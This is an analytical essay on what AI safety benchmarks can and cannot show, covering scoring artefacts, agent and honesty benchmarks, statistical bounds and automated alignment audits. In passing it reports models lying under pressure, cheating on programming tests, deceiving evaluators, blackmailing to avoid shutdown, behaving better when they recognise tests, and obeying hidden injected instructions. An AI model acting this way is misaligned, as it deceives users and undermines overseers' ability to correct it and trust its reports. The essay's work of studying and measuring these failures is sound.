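Model P is perfectly calibrated, while Model Q is wrong ten times as often as its stated confidence implies, yet Q has a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Brier scores of chat models had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues scored the same models on calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%. The correlation was higher on some other tests, reaching 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, so removing the Brier score's refinement term does not always remove the whole correlation with accuracy.

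The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because the model's accuracy stays nearly the same and most of any change in the score comes from calibration. It is misleading when used to compare different models.

A scoring rule can also give a high score to a model that makes no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

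F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a fraction π of the records are unsafe and a model labels every record "unsafe". Its recall is 1 because it catches all the unsafe records, and its precision is π because that fraction of its labels is correct. Its F1 score is therefore 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the F1 score is 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored below 0.690, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records as safe, more than any other model, but scored only 0.702 because it missed some of the unsafe ones. The problem is worse when unsafe records are more common. If they made up 90% of the benchmark, a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.947.

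The scoring rule also affects whether R-Judge appears to measure capability. Wang and colleagues scored the same answers from 20 models in three ways and compared each set of scores with the models' MMLU scores. The correlation was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records), and 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model judged safe. Researchers who report a capabilities correlation should therefore name the scoring rule as well as the benchmark.

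### Four benchmarks for AI agents

The F1 result comes from a July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, who asked whether a developer choosing a model to run as an agent could rely on any one safety score. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge and three other benchmarks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to support any conclusion, but 18 completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

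The three benchmarks ranked those 18 models very differently. Each score in the table runs from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer.

| Model | R-Judge, safe records cleared | InjecAgent, hidden instructions resisted | AgentHarm, harmful work not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
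| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

Some disagreement is expected, because judging records and refusing harmful tasks are different skills. But a company could quote AgentHarm alone and truthfully advertise Llama-3.1-8B as the safest of the 18 models. That model is one of the smallest, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so part of its high score may come from incompetence. A more capable model that attempted harmful tasks just as often would score lower.

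The audit also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, the correlation between judging safe records to be safe on R-Judge and avoiding harm on AgentHarm was −0.64, which Wang and colleagues at first took for a trade-off. With 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The figure for all 18 is also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models can put it between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer.

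They then compared the models' safety with a measure of knowledge built from MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More knowledgeable models did better at ordinary agent tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (the correlation between knowledge and safety was −0.44). When newer models were added, for a total of 40, that correlation changed to −0.16, though the change could be due to chance.

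Models with similar knowledge often differed greatly in safety. Among the more knowledgeable models, one avoided blackmail and leaking in only 1% of its decisions and another in all of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes a similar spread in newer models, with the estimated cost of reliably breaking the safeguards of four leading systems varying more than a hundredfold. Differences this large suggest that developers can strongly influence safety at a given level of capability, although the data don't show which of their choices matter.

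After adjusting for knowledge, better AgentHarm scores still correlated with greater resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks (0.72, with a 95% range of 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so the result supports AgentHarm as a test of that willingness but is little evidence about other kinds of safety.

In their audit, Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call the whole analysis exploratory. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, not skill with tools, and adjusting for knowledge may not remove the effects of skill with tools. With 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.62. When the audit finds no link between a safety score and another measure, a moderately strong link could still exist.

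### What a capabilities correlation can establish

A safety property that improves as models become more capable has still improved. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better informed, whether or not a safety team deserves the credit. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models can be safer in particular respects, but deny that total risk must therefore fall, because the same models may also contain more information about weapons. The correlation between safety scores and capability bears on what caused an improvement, which matters much more to a funder deciding what to pay for than to someone who only wants to know how today's models behave.

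A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would measure nothing, and its correlation with capability would be near zero. Smaller amounts of random error also pull correlations towards zero, which can make a poor benchmark look distinct from capability. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the benchmark's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that is not random. With a true correlation of 80% and a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation will be about 80% × 0.5 = 40%. Anyone who reports a low correlation should therefore report the benchmark's reliability too.

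Safety and capability could rise together even if neither produced the other, because a company with enough money to train a very large model can also pay for more safety training. The base models provide a partial check because they had not received that training. ETHICS and TruthfulQA still had correlations of 70% with capability in base models, so safety training cannot explain the whole pattern.

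Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, tried to separate safety from general capability by keeping the model fixed and changing its instructions. They told models to answer as a person with certain traits, such as being extremely careless or extremely sociable. Telling Meta's Llama 4 to be neither agreeable nor disagreeable raised its TruthfulQA score by 9.2 percentage points and lowered its MMLU score by 0.9. Telling GPT-4.1 to be disagreeable, careless and anxious lowered its score on everyday moral questions in ETHICS by 26.4 points and its MMLU score by less than 3.

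Fitz and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 study, conclude that such scores are not simply by-products of capability, and that researchers should not neglect a benchmark just because its scores rise with scale. The experiment shows that something other than capability can change the scores, but a correlation of 81% already allowed for that, since it leaves about a third of the variation in ranks unexplained (1 − 0.81² = 0.34). The experiment also doesn't show that differences in personality explain why one company's model outscores another's, because a model that obeys an instruction to be careless will give careless answers. Fitz and colleagues used only one style of prompt, and they accept that their controls for capability were incomplete.

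The 2024 study's treatment of scalable oversight is open to a different objection. Scores on QuALITY and GPQA track capability closely, but oversight researchers mostly use these tests as a source of problems, to measure whether a weak judge reaches more correct answers with help, such as a debate, than without it. More capable models will get more questions right, but that doesn't show whether debate helps the judge.

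Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop following a rule such as "compare methods on the same model" once a benchmark becomes popular. Early research on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used a standard measure that controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually moved away from it. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as calibration error does. Their evidence gives a funder good reason to check how an applicant will use QuALITY, but not to reject every oversight experiment that includes it.

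A funder can estimate the differential progress from a single method directly. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point on a capabilities score goes with 3 more points on a safety benchmark. A new training method raises one model's capabilities score by 2 points and its safety score by 10. The capabilities gain would account for 6 of those 10 points, so the differential gain is 4. The 3-point figure depends on which models are used to calculate it, so the estimate is worth repeating with several groups of models.

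### Leaving problems to scale

Ren and colleagues think researchers should concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow. If a benchmark measures a safety property and its scores rise with capability, later models will probably improve on it anyway, so a researcher's time is better spent elsewhere. This resembles the case for working on neglected problems, except that the other work addressing the problem is ordinary capability research.

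This advice holds only if the benchmark captures the property it is meant to measure. A high correlation could mean that scale is solving the problem, in which case a funder can move on. It could also mean that the benchmark measures something else, in which case work on the problem may have made no progress and the funder should pay for a better test. The correlation is the same in both cases, so someone has to examine what the tasks measure. Rising scores on TruthfulQA, for example, are good evidence that models know more facts, but weak evidence that they have stopped saying things they know to be false.

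Trends can also reverse. When researchers first tested models on TruthfulQA, larger ones did worse because they had picked up more human misconceptions, but still larger models later did better. A funder applying the advice to the early results would have prioritised truthfulness just before scale began to improve it. The opposite mistake, dropping a problem because scale is improving it, is more dangerous because the problem may come back when nobody is working on it.

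Even when scale solves a problem, it may take too long. Suppose agents meet a million malicious hidden instructions a year and obey 20% of them in the first year, and that this rate halves every year as models improve. The rate will fall below 1% in the sixth year, but over the first five years agents will have obeyed about 390,000 of those instructions. Research that cut the rate in each of those years to half of what it would otherwise have been would have prevented about 194,000 of them. Whether that research is worth funding depends on how much harm each failure does, and if a single failure could be catastrophic, it is a bad plan to wait for scale to solve the problem.

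Some properties may improve with scale only because safety researchers keep working on them. For example, refusal training might work better on larger models because they understand requests better, but only if developers keep using it. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this. They count it as a success when a widely adopted technique makes safety rise with capability, and say researchers can then move to other problems. A funder who follows this advice should first make sure that someone will maintain the technique.

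### Separating honesty from accuracy

Several of the same researchers later built a benchmark for the property that TruthfulQA misses. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a model as lying when it states something that contradicts its own belief in order to make someone else believe it. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it has no incentive to say anything else.

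The benchmark has about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Testers ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the claim calls for a yes-or-no answer. They also give it a prompt that creates a reason to lie, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. Another AI model extracts the position taken in each response. Testers infer the model's belief from the answers it gave without pressure. They compare that belief with the facts to measure accuracy, and with the statement made under pressure to measure honesty.

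*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts make it useful to lie about a well-known fact, and others give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. The rest involve defending an earlier falsehood, inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains false claims, and producing disinformation on request.

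In the results from March 2025, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures do not describe current systems. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. This suggests that models trained with more compute knew more facts but were not more likely to state them truthfully under pressure.

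Part of the negative figure could come from the scoring rule, because Ren and colleagues don't count an answer as a lie if the model has no consistent belief for it to contradict. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 50% of the claims and lies about 60% of those, while a large model has beliefs about 90% and lies about 50% of those. The small model lies about 30% of all claims and the large one about 45%, so the large model looks less honest even though it lies less often when it has a belief. Dividing the number of lies by the number of claims the model has beliefs about would remove this effect.

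MASK has other weaknesses. According to Scale Labs, part of the company that helped build it, the prompt writers targeted seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and looked for prompts that made them lie. The lie rates are therefore far higher than ordinary users would see, and the comparison may be somewhat unfair to those seven. Researchers who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic scoring 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little. Some prompts also instruct the model to mislead someone, and people may disagree about whether a model that complies is dishonest or merely obedient.

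Even so, researchers can use a benchmark of this kind to test honesty separately from accuracy, a distinction Hendrycks and Mazeika draw. Researchers working on debate could measure a model before and after training and report each outcome separately. The table uses invented figures to show what three training methods might do.

| | Accurate beliefs | Honest under pressure | Evasive or no belief | Lies | MASK honesty score |
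|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 35% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Method X | 78% | 35% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Method Y | 70% | 47% | 25% | 28% | 72% |
| Method Z | 70% | 35% | 37% | 28% | 72% |

Method X made the model more knowledgeable but no more honest, which is a gain in capability. Method Y made it more honest at the same level of accuracy, which is differential progress. Method Z only taught the model to avoid questions, but it gets the same honesty score as Y because MASK's score is 100% minus the share of lies. A model that never committed to an answer would score 100%, much as a model that always says "unsafe" does well on R-Judge. A developer who shows that a model evades fewer questions and tells fewer lies makes a stronger case than one who reports the honesty score alone.

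## What a benchmark score can support

Even a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy supports a narrower claim than most developers want to make. Suppose a company's chatbot refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the company announces that the chatbot is safe to release. That conclusion depends on several inferences from the score, and any of them can be wrong even though the score is correct.

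The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validity as a feature of the conclusions people draw from a test, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies his approach to machine learning and asks researchers to state the conclusion they intend to draw and the conditions under which it follows. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses Kane's sequence of four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Someone choosing a research programme also has to reason about models that do not exist yet, so the table replaces the decision with an inference about later models.

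| Inference | What the company would conclude | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From the items to the property | Refusing these requests shows unwillingness to help with crime | Agreement with other tests of the same property, and less agreement with tests of different ones |
| From the sample to all cases | The chatbot would refuse about 99% of all such requests | A representative choice of requests, enough of them, and a margin of error |
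| From the test setting to use | It will refuse as often when real users ask | Data on what users ask and how, and checks after release |
| From today's model to later ones | The next model, trained the same way, will also refuse | New tests on each generation, and a reason to expect the result to last |

Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for weak evidence for another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that the evidence often comes from separate studies, whose findings may not combine into a single argument. One team might show that a test measures refusal of single questions in English, and another might show that refusal in long French conversations predicts less harm in use. Even if both teams are right, a company could not conclude from their findings that a good score on the English test predicts less harm.

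### From the items to the property

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks establish it. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445, using keywords and help from a language model, and had 29 experts review those. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned concepts that people define in different ways, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property.

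Only 8.1% of these benchmarks dealt with alignment. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

Researchers can test construct validity by looking at which benchmarks agree. Two tests of bias should rank models in a similar order, and should agree with each other more than either does with a test of reasoning. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of the same ability usually agreed. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

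A benchmark's scoring format sometimes affected how it ranked models more than its subject did. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark produced rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal benchmarks in which an AI judge graded free answers. When Desai and colleagues analysed format and subject together, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

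Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result in a company's release documents, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The passage does not contain the answer, and a model might choose "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Comparing correlations in this way can also support a benchmark. Scores on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), correlated far more strongly with other tests of over-refusal than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

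The safety benchmarks may agree only weakly because "bias" covers several unrelated properties, so weak agreement does not prove that researchers built them badly. But, as with the agent benchmarks, a company cannot rely on a single safety benchmark to call its model unbiased.

Some scores also depend on people agreeing about what is harmful. Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers. One, who works on mental health, said that psychiatrists struggle to agree about harm even within their own field. He held training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring his experts closer to agreement. Another developer thought a benchmark should represent such disagreements because stereotypes, for example, differ between countries.

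### From the sample to all cases

A benchmark's items are a sample of all the cases its makers could have used. About 39% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on data that was easy to obtain, and 17.1% chose at least some items at random. Convenient items can be unusual in ways that nobody intended. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on it is weak evidence that the model can handle harder numbers.

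Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, readers can mistake luck for progress. If one model refuses 92 of 100 randomly chosen dangerous requests and another refuses 97 of a separate 100, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points, so the second model may be no better than the first.

### When testers find no failures

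Safety claims often concern failures so rare that a test finds none. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 10,000 such trials, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. The true number could be far smaller, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000.

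*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies these formulas to eight public test suites. The table extends the calculation to 10,000 trials and 100 million uses.

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 950,000 | 73% |
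| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 570,000 | 59% |
| 2,100 (the largest of the eight) | 0.14% | 140,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 | less than 0.01% |

Most of these suites have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100 attempts. None has the about 3,000 prompts needed for the same chance of seeing one that happens once in 1,000 attempts.

Testers can easily overstate the number of independent trials. If they run 100 prompts 100 times each, and failure depends almost entirely on the prompt, they have effectively run only 100 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, a hundred times higher than it would be for 10,000 independent trials. Repetition still helps testers find failures that happen only occasionally on the same prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026)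 reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how often they fail when testers repeat the prompts.

A test can also miss failures that did occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report that they found none. If an automatic grader detects only half of a model's failures, 10,000 trials with no recorded failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

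Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show directly that it happens less than once in a million uses. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) builds on an older method that needs fewer trials, in which testers estimate the probability of each step leading to the failure and multiply the results. Suppose an agent can cause a disaster only by finding a password, deciding to misuse it, and getting past a monitor. If each step happens 1% of the time once the previous steps have happened, the probability of disaster is one in a million. Testers could start 1,000 trials at each stage, see each step happen about ten times, and get a rough estimate from 3,000 trials. They would have to start from realistic situations, though, and the estimate would omit any route to disaster they had not thought of.

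*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the chance of encountering a failure that testers have not seen before. Testers can stop when the bound is low enough. The bound assumes that they draw inputs independently from a fixed distribution, so it applies to users' requests only if those requests follow the same distribution.

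### From the test setting to use

The rule of three depends on the same assumption. If 1% of real use consists of long conversations that the testers left out, and the model fails in 5% of them, it will fail 50,000 times in 100 million uses, more than the 30,000 that the upper bound allowed. A million more tests without long conversations would not reveal these failures. If the testers know nothing about the missing 1%, they have to allow for the model failing in all of it, which raises the upper bound from 0.03% to about 1%. The bound also no longer holds if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, because the tests then measure behaviour that users will not see.

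Most safety benchmarks look quite unlike ordinary use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found benchmarks through a keyword search of conference papers and preprints. They kept adding to their sample until new benchmarks stopped revealing new patterns, and reached 210. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding. They found that:

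- 68% used isolated single-turn exchanges, in which the model receives one message and gives one answer
- 81% tested only for known risks that the designers had specified in advance
- 89% used fixed data
- 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates.

Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as indicative, and they did not draw the sample at random. But only very large coding errors would overturn the finding that most of these benchmarks use single exchanges.

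A real user can rephrase a request that the model refuses. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues combined the refusal rates of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with each topic's share of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

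| Topic | Requests refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Estimated harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are similar, but the estimated number of harmful answers is almost ten times higher for sexual content. These estimates are rough because WildChat's users are not typical, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and real queries on a topic may be milder than the benchmark's. The last column also gives every harmful answer equal weight, although one answer that helps with a terrorist attack could do more damage than thousands of explicit stories. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between degrees of severity.

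A model's potential harm depends on how many people use it, too. Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave substandard answers 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate relies on assumptions about how often teenagers ask such questions, and Yu and colleagues did not observe actual harm.

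### From today's model to later ones

A benchmark may measure different things in older and newer models. Its questions can enter the training data of later models, which may then reproduce memorised answers instead of working them out. *The Price of Intelligence* checked capability benchmarks for signs of this and found that six of the nine it could check worked differently for models released in different years. A later model can therefore score higher without an equal improvement in the property the benchmark is meant to measure.

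Scores can also bunch together near the top. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart reliably. A small gain on such a benchmark is poor evidence that the newer model is better.

Generalising a benchmark result to later models requires unpublished items for each generation and evidence that the benchmark still measures the same property. Desai and colleagues offer a modest example of such evidence. They repeated their analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and the main patterns held in both groups. This supports generalising between models released a year or two apart, but gives much less support for generalising to systems with very different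 abilities.

Somebody also has to keep the benchmark up to date. Only one of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed regularly updated his benchmark. He gave each dataset an expiry date because he expected companies to add published prompts to their training data almost immediately. Another had planned to maintain his, but lost the incentive when he did not hear whether anyone had adopted it. The industry developers relied on internal tests, which change constantly and so may reflect real use better, but outsiders can seldom check them.

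Four of the five developers interviewed did not regularly update their benchmarks, but five interviews cannot show how common this is. If the five had been a random sample, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 34% of developers do not regularly update theirs. They were not a random sample, so the interviews do not support even that conclusion.

### Showing that a failure is absent

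A company that calls a model safe is claiming that certain failures will not happen. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that this sets safety research apart from most AI research. One good translation proves that a model can translate, but a model might still help someone build a weapon after any number of refusals. He adds that safety researchers have to limit the worst outcomes, while other AI researchers mostly report average performance.

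Navaie compares this with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, so designers have to rely on other evidence, such as analysis of the design and its backup systems. Navaie applies to AI the principle that the worse a failure would be, the stronger the evidence against it should be. He does not propose the same figure for AI, because nobody can list all the ways a model might fail or say how often each occurs.

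He proposes eight norms for safety research. Researchers should work openly, report all their results, claim no more than their evidence supports, and get independent verification. They should also look after their data and code, invite attempts to break their results, record what remains uncertain, and explain which decisions the work can inform. In another of his lists, the eighth norm is instead "epistemic hygiene", for example keeping speculation apart from fact.

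The demands increase with the stakes. Exploratory work has to label its conjectures, record its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a result that a company uses to justify a release should meet all eight norms. A young programme could therefore get a grant without first proving that its method is safe, since pursuing a method does not require accepting it as safe.

Navaie examined ten current alignment papers. None cited independent verification of its central claim, whether by replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

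Navaie coded the ten papers alone. His 95% range for the share that cite independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8%, and he concludes that such citations cannot be common. But a quarter of all papers would be a substantial number, and the range is valid only for a random sample. Other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, so the original paper can't cite the replication. His planned study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, would be more convincing if it also included a search for later replications.

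Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe. His norms are meant to produce claims that outsiders can inspect and challenge, a more achievable aim. But he also writes that people should presume any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. Taken literally, that would rule out every release, because no analysis of such a system could be exhaustive. A laboratory would do better to state the highest failure rate consistent with its evidence and explain why it could tolerate that rate.

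### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still valuable, and the limits on what a good score can show apply less to bad scores. Without shared benchmarks, outsiders would struggle to compare companies, because each could report only the tests on which its own model does best. The EU AI Act also asks for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as Bean and colleagues point out in a summary of their review.

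A fixed benchmark can also give early warning. If a company runs the same 1,000 requests on each new version, and the number of harmful answers rises from 20 to 60, the increase is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Engineers can then look for the cause before release, even if they don't know how closely the requests resemble real use.

Benchmarks are most conclusive when a model fails. A single confirmed case of a model giving working instructions for a weapon refutes the claim that it never does so, even if the testers chose the prompt because they expected it to produce that result. They still have to check that the answer is harmful and that they ran the model with its usual safeguards. A laboratory can reasonably delay a release because of one such result, although no single good score would justify releasing the model.

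## Whether better scores from newer models show progress on safety

In the safety tests that developers ran and reported in 2025 and 2026, newer models usually misbehaved less than older ones. Some researchers take this as evidence that alignment is improving. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which sets out one writer's intuitions, accepts that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, but argues that the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability.

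### How developers score the audits

The main evidence is the automated audit, in which one AI model tries to make another misbehave and a third judges what happened. The system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes Anthropic's version. Anthropic uses about 1,600 scenarios, mostly written by hand, and runs each one twice. The investigating model can play the user, invent the results of tool calls, or give the tested model a real computer in an isolated environment. The judge scores each session on several dozen dimensions. The broadest is "misaligned behavior", which covers helping people do harm and taking harmful actions unprompted.

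*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model averaged about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Very different sets of scores can produce that average. For example, 3,200 sessions would average about 1.4 if 40% scored 2 and the rest scored 1, or if 142 scored 10 and the rest scored 1.

The judge scores every session on every dimension, relevant or not, so the averages depend on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic therefore advises using the scores mainly to compare models. The company also changes its investigators and adds new measures between releases, so comparisons are safest within a single round of testing. For this reason, the table gives rankings, next to Anthropic's own ratings of misalignment risk. The first rating comes from Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025).

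| Model | Result on the automated audit | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, released later that year | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Better than earlier models on nearly all safety measures | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Best so far | Very low |
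| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Low |

Anthropic's ratings did not follow the scores. It rated Opus 5 "very low" largely because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating, and because the company found no new worrying traits. Anthropic also rated Claude Sonnet 5 "very low", though higher than earlier Sonnet models.

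A system can score slightly worse and still be safer. When Opus 5 receives certain risky requests, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This combination did slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some dimensions, but Anthropic believes it is safer because Opus 4.8 is less able to help with anything dangerous.

### What Leike and Hubinger conclude from the scores

Two alignment researchers at Anthropic have drawn different lessons from this record. Jan Leike gave the optimistic one in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He had been nervous in early 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests, deceived people in evaluations, and in many cases were willing to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Over the next six months, audit results improved with Sonnet 4.5 and again with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about the same level.

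Leike was most impressed by how easily developers could change this behaviour. His colleagues made some new training data to deal with blackmail and similar actions. The rate of these actions fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when he wrote.

He does not think the scores show that anyone can align a superhuman system. Researchers are still working "on easy mode", he writes, because they can read and understand what models produce. His optimism depends on the more modest goal of building a model that developers can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. That model could then work on aligning superhuman systems while people check what it does.

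Evan Hubinger, who proposed the four questions applied earlier to debate, also considers most current models "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he argues that this is weak evidence about later systems because developers have not yet faced the problems expected to make alignment hard. People can still check a model's work, so nobody has had to supervise a system they cannot understand. The misaligned models found so far were also easy to catch, because they wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning and testers could trigger the misbehaviour with invented scenarios.

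Hubinger worries most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which would reward them for gaining resources and influence. About two years earlier he had put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%, and he thought developers had barely begun such training. Separately, he lowered his estimate of the chance that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned model from 5–10% to 1–5%, because developers had scaled up this training a great deal without the problem appearing.

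The two men agree that the scores are good and that the hardest problem is unsolved, but they disagree about how much of the remaining work developers can expect to hand over to AI. Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but points out that making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems first. A reader who replied to Leike added that copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, leaving no independent researcher to notice them.

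Leike's view gives funders more reason to support improving current training methods and automating research. Hubinger's view favours work, such as interpretability, that does not rely on people being able to judge a model by its behaviour. Neither view is a reason to stop funding alignment work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike's warning that a solvable problem still has to be solved, and Ryan Greenblatt's opinion that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try.

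### Training towards the test

Scores can improve because developers train models on the kinds of failure they test for. In Leike's blackmail example, his colleagues saw a failure and made training data to correct it, and the score improved. He also says audits have helped guide Anthropic's training. Training in this way is a sensible way to fix a known fault, but it makes the score less informative about faults that nobody has looked for.

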